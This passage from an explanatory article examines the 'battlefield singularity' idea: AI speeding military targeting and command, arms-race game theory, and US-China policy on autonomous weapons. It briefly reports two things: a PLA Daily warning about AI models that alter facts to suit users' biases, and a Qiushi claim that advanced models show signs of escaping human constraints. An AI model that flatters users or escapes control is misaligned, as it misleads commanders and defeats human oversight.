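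The same technology can also strengthen the checks. After Minab, Palantir added functions that look for contradictions in the intelligence behind a target, and Central Command expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. Faster information can sometimes give people more time to decide. The head of Air Force special operations said that AI had cut the time it takes to get threat warnings into cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

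### Gaza, Syria and Ukraine

The best-known figure for the time spent on human review comes from Gaza. *"Lavender"* (Abraham 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, quoted intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system had marked as a militant, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that its analysts verify targets independently. If the officers were right, human approval was little more than a formality. Many of the targets were at home with their families, so here too the pressure came from the number of targets.

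Sometimes the fighting itself does set the deadline. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven spotted a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two of the three men inside died. The third, who lost an arm, said they were farm laborers on their way home, which the US military disputed. It was a person who judged the vehicle to be a threat, in the middle of a raid and with little chance to learn more.

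In Ukraine, jamming has done more than the need for faster reactions to push drones toward autonomy. When jamming cuts the radio link, the pilot can no longer steer, so developers let the drone fly the last stretch on its own to a target the pilot has already chosen. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025) reports that this can raise the share of successful attacks from 10 or 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent.

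Letting the drone choose its own target is harder. A Ukrainian drone maker told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half the targets, because the rest are camouflaged. The same article cites 2024 data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad conditions, compared with 84 percent overall for human analysts. Maven has improved since then, so the gap may have closed. But camouflage works against any camera, and the people using it will adapt to better software.

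### Campaigns and war aims

Speed has mattered much less at the level of a whole war. According to O'Connor, Cooper was telling Washington by July 2026 that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets in Iran. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Feldstein thinks that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of the strikes for progress toward victory, while Cooper maintains that the campaign achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days. Both can be right, because destroying a list of targets doesn't determine what the other government will do next. This part of the war fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument well, since the United States had plenty of predictions about where to strike but too little judgment about what the strikes were for.

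Flattery is a further problem with command software, and more speed would make it worse. A general is worse off with a flattering answer in two seconds than with an honest one from a staff officer a day later. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that *PLA Daily* warned in June 2026 of AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases.

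But the Iran war doesn't rule out Chen Hanghui's larger prediction. He was writing about wars in which machines on both sides set the pace, and Iran had nothing comparable to Maven. Commanders in a war between two equally automated forces might have far less time than the Americans had in 2026. No one has yet fought such a war, and the published planning tests don't simulate one.

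## How the idea entered arms-race and governance debates

### Hyperwar and the singularity

The Americans John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, who ran the AI company SparkCognition, described a war between automated forces four months before Kania's report came out. They called it "hyperwar" in the July 2017 issue of *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) summarized the article that August. In its scenarios, swarms of autonomous weapons fight on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks without waiting for human decisions. In a later extract, Husain and Allen have people set broad goals while machines plan the mission, carry it out and adapt to events.

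This is nearly the same division of labor as Chen's, so the expectation was never unique to China. In a December 2021 talk summarized by NSI (2021), Allen said that the time to complete the OODA loop could fall to almost nothing, and he therefore urged the United States to adopt the technology early and move through the loop fastest. The idea still appears in American military writing. An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes systems that act automatically once a prediction passes a confidence threshold that a person set beforehand.

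Kania's term spread slowly. An early notice, Defense & Aerospace Report's *CNAS' 'Battlefield Singularity'*, presented her report as a study of the AI race between the United States and China and never explained the title. Scharre, who had written the report's preface, did more to spread the term. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he credited the idea to "some Chinese scholars" and cited Kania and Chen in a footnote. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), he quoted Chen as writing that, at the singularity, the human brain "must give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines."

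Scharre added his own argument that people could not directly command thousands of drones that each move independently, even if the fighting were slow. A commander usually directs three to five subordinate units, because nobody can keep track of a hundred at once. AI has no such limit and could coordinate the drones, though Scharre thought this was probably decades away, if it came at all.

By December 2025 Paul Scharre was using the term for war in general. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he still credited "battlefield singularity" to Chinese scholars, although the full phrase is probably Kania's and the idea comes from a single Chinese article. He expected something close to it in 30 or 40 years, and much sooner in cyberspace. Even then missiles would need time to fly, so he thought a missile exchange would last hours and a ground invasion at least days.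 CNAS's notice for the interview, *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), doesn't mention China. It describes humanity as "hurtling toward" the singularity, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast of 30 or 40 years.

Kania's research also reached policymakers through her February 2017 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, on the PLA's move toward unmanned and "intelligentized" warfare. *US-China Multilateralism in the Age of Military AI* (Araya and He, 2024) cites her 2017 work for the much broader point that AI is a general-purpose technology able to reshape military systems. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up to advise on competition in AI, devoted a chapter of its 2021 report to autonomous weapons and the risks of AI in war. It expected Russia and China to field systems with less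 testing than American ones.

### Why both sides might automate

According to the racing argument, two governments that both prefer human review could still end up without it. Robert Work asked in 2016 what the United States should do if its rivals' machines made worse decisions than American forces but made them faster. Scharre treats this as a *security dilemma*, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make another less safe. The other country responds in kind, and both may end up worse off than if neither had started.

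An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Two rival countries each decide whether officers must review attacks or machines may act alone. If both keep human review, each scores 6 points. If only one automates, its speed raises its score to 10 and cuts the other's to 2. If both automate, neither has an advantage and each is back at 6. But automated forces can also start a war by accident. The chance is 10 percent if one country automates and 15 percent if both do, and an accidental war costs each country 20 points. Subtracting the average loss gives these scores, with country A's first:

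| Illustration: an accidental war costs 20 | B keeps human review | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human review** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A automates** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Whatever B does, A scores higher by automating. A gets 8 instead of 6 if B keeps human review, and 3 instead of 0 if B automates. B faces the same choice, so both automate and score 3, although both would have scored 6 if they had kept human review. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep human review would not solve it, because each country would gain by breaking the promise.

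The game changes if an accidental war costs 60 points:

| Illustration: an accidental war costs 60 | B keeps human review | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human review** | 6, 6 | −4, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, −4 | −3, −3 |

Now each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do, whether that is automating or keeping human review. With these numbers, A should keep human review as long as it thinks the chance that B will too is more than one in three. Reassurance is therefore useful here, though it wasn't when an accidental war did less damage. If an accidental war means a loss of more than 80 points, human review is the better choice whatever the other country does.

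Real governments don't know these numbers, and they can automate a ship's guns without automating the decision to retaliate. The outcome also depends on how much more dangerous two automated forces are than one. If the chance of an accident when both sides automate were 25 percent instead of 15, human review would be better at a cost of 60, even against a country that had already automated.

Kania thought the danger would grow when two such forces met, because American and Chinese systems would learn from different data and might misread each other in ways nobody had foreseen. Near the end of the report, she warned that the pressure to outpace an enemy by automating weapons and command would increase the risk of "momentum-driven escalation". She does not define the phrase, but the context suggests a crisis that keeps growing because each side's systems respond before anyone has decided they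 should.

Scharre compares this to a "flash crash", in which trading algorithms react to one another within milliseconds and prices suddenly plunge. Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast. That works because a regulator can impose the same rule on every trader, but no one can impose one on two countries at war.

### Objections to the arms-race label

Kania soon turned against the phrase "arms race". She had used it, with a question mark, in the title of a March 2017 article for The National Interest, and her CNAS report warned of "destabilizing arms race dynamics". In *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (Defense One, April 2018), she called the concept too simplistic. AI is a collection of techniques with uses as ordinary as predicting when equipment will need repair, and much of the research is civilian and international. She also thought that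 armies, even those that cared less about law and ethics, might refuse to give up human control because of the risks. She was still making the case in 2020, when Gady interviewed her about the "fallacy" of an AI arms race in *Elsa B. Kania on Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition*.

The fact that AI is not a weapon weakens the racing argument only slightly, because two countries can cooperate on medical AI while competing to shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it. Her point about control weakens the argument more. If armies already treat losing control as a very serious harm, their situation resembles the second or third version of the example, where restraint is possible.

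Scharre tested the label "arms race" against a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, who reserved it for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast, by more than 10 percent a year instead of the usual 4 or 5. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon put $5 billion into AI research in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Doubling that sum in one year would have raised total spending by less than 1 percent. The estimate is now old, and spending was not the main worry in Chen's prediction. Scharre still uses the term for an "arms race in speed", which he borrows from biology, where predators and prey can both evolve to run faster without either gaining on the other.

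Scharre also worries about hasty development. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed four times before it entered service, killing 30 American service members. Under schedule pressure, the program had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused one of the crashes, which killed 19 of the 30. Scharre uses the case to show that armed forces may take shortcuts on testing to get a new technology they want. The Pentagon did this even though no rival was racing it to build the same aircraft, so such accidents can happen without a race, though a race would make them more likely.

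Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argue in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race is itself dangerous, because it can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and can raise the risk of conflict. The example with the more damaging war shows one way this could happen. If officials keep hearing that the other country is racing, they may come to think the chance of its restraint is below one in three, and then they automate. An essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) also warns that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling.

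Some of the people who tell the story of an AI race also profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the story in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, and how the investor Marc Andreessen used it in an essay against AI safety regulation. Those who believe in the race can fairly reply that a rival doesn't stop building weapons because Americans stop mentioning them. But that reply needs evidence of what the PLA is building, and Chen's article provides none.

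### Is the United States the cautious side?

In 2017 Kania contrasted a PLA that might take humans out of the loop with an American military whose leaders promised to keep humans in charge. Ashton Carter, who had recently left office as secretary of defense, had said the United States would "never" pursue true autonomy. Kania acknowledged that the promise could be hard to keep.

American policy was looser than the promise to keep a human in the loop. The Pentagon issued its main rule, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might meet that standard by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, without approving each shot. Scharre, who led the team that wrote the original policy, told Rodriguez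 that a human in the loop is "not actually official US policy", although senior officers often talk as if it were. The directive also excludes cyber operations, where Scharre expects people to lose control first.

Having people select every target, as American forces did in Iran, thus goes beyond what the directive requires. The practice may also be easy to abandon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already run fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous.

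On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use judgment. A Senate panel, by contrast, approved a bill that would tighten the rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. The bill would define it as requiring human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and records of how it chose its targets.

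Hegseth has accepted the race and reached the conclusion that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. Lawfare quotes him as saying that in military AI "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." On September 30 he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). By December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Such a command could still keep people supervising its weapons, but its creation is hard to square with the idea that scruples hold America back.

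China also officially supported some limits. In December 2016 its diplomats submitted a paper to a UN conference on conventional weapons that called for regulating fully autonomous weapons under international law. Kania doubted that this would restrain the PLA, which has a tradition of "legal warfare", or using law as a weapon against opponents. China's next proposal, in April 2018, gave her more reason for doubt because it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. Its definition also covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started. A weapon with an off switch would escape the ban, even if it fought too fast for anyone to use the switch in time.

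Both governments have therefore chosen wording that allows most of the weapons they might want. The clearest public push for speed in 2026 came from Washington. But the PLA reveals much less about its internal rules, so the comparison is better evidence that the United States is rushing than that China is holding back.

### The report's advice and what governments did

Kania feared escalation, so she recommended a Pentagon working group on how AI could destabilize a crisis, standard tests before fielding, and fail-safes or "circuit breakers". She also wanted unofficial or semi-official talks with China. She thought a complete ban on autonomous weapons was probably infeasible because great powers would not give up something they considered critical to their future strength. In her 2018 article she added a Cold War precedent, in which the United States developed electronic locks to prevent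 unauthorized use of nuclear weapons and later shared the technology openly because it was safer if its rivals had them too.

The Pentagon took up her advice on testing, at least in writing. The 2023 directive calls for rigorous checks of hardware and software. The revision will determine whether those checks remain in place under the order for faster deployment.

Events have so far supported her doubts about a ban. In April 2018, 26 countries supported a ban, and a UN expert group was already discussing the subject. Nearly eight years later, the Congressional Research Service (2026) found that international forums still had not agreed on a definition of the weapons. The UN group works by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty.

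A separate series of summits on responsible military AI (REAIM) had more modest goals but also struggled to win support. Araya and He report that China endorsed the call to action from the first summit in 2023, but not the political declaration that the United States introduced there. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in Spain signed the final declaration, and that the United States and China both declined.

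Direct talks between the two countries achieved more. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre considers the agreement significant, even though he calls human control of nuclear weapons "a really low bar". Inspectors can't check such a rule as easily as they can count missile silos, because it exists in another country's software and procedures. He argues that this matters less when a government would follow the rule anyway. Nuclear launch is the obvious real case of the third version of the example, in which an accident would do so much harm that human review is the better choice even if the other side automates. An agreement on conventional weapons would be harder to reach, because a government could gain by cheating.

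In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The plan goes beyond Kania's proposal because the governments themselves would be talking. A channel could help in a crisis that lasts for days, but not in an exchange that ends before officials can use it.

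Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen that November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Even Bessent's version is broad enough that the supervising commanders in Chen's prediction would count as "involved".

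The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, which had published the Joint Staff Department's praise of AlphaGo in 2016, carried a very different article. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article is about AI that people cannot control, while Chen had in mind machines that serve their commanders but act too fast for them to follow. It doesn't bind the PLA, but a Chinese officer who distrusts automated command can now cite it.
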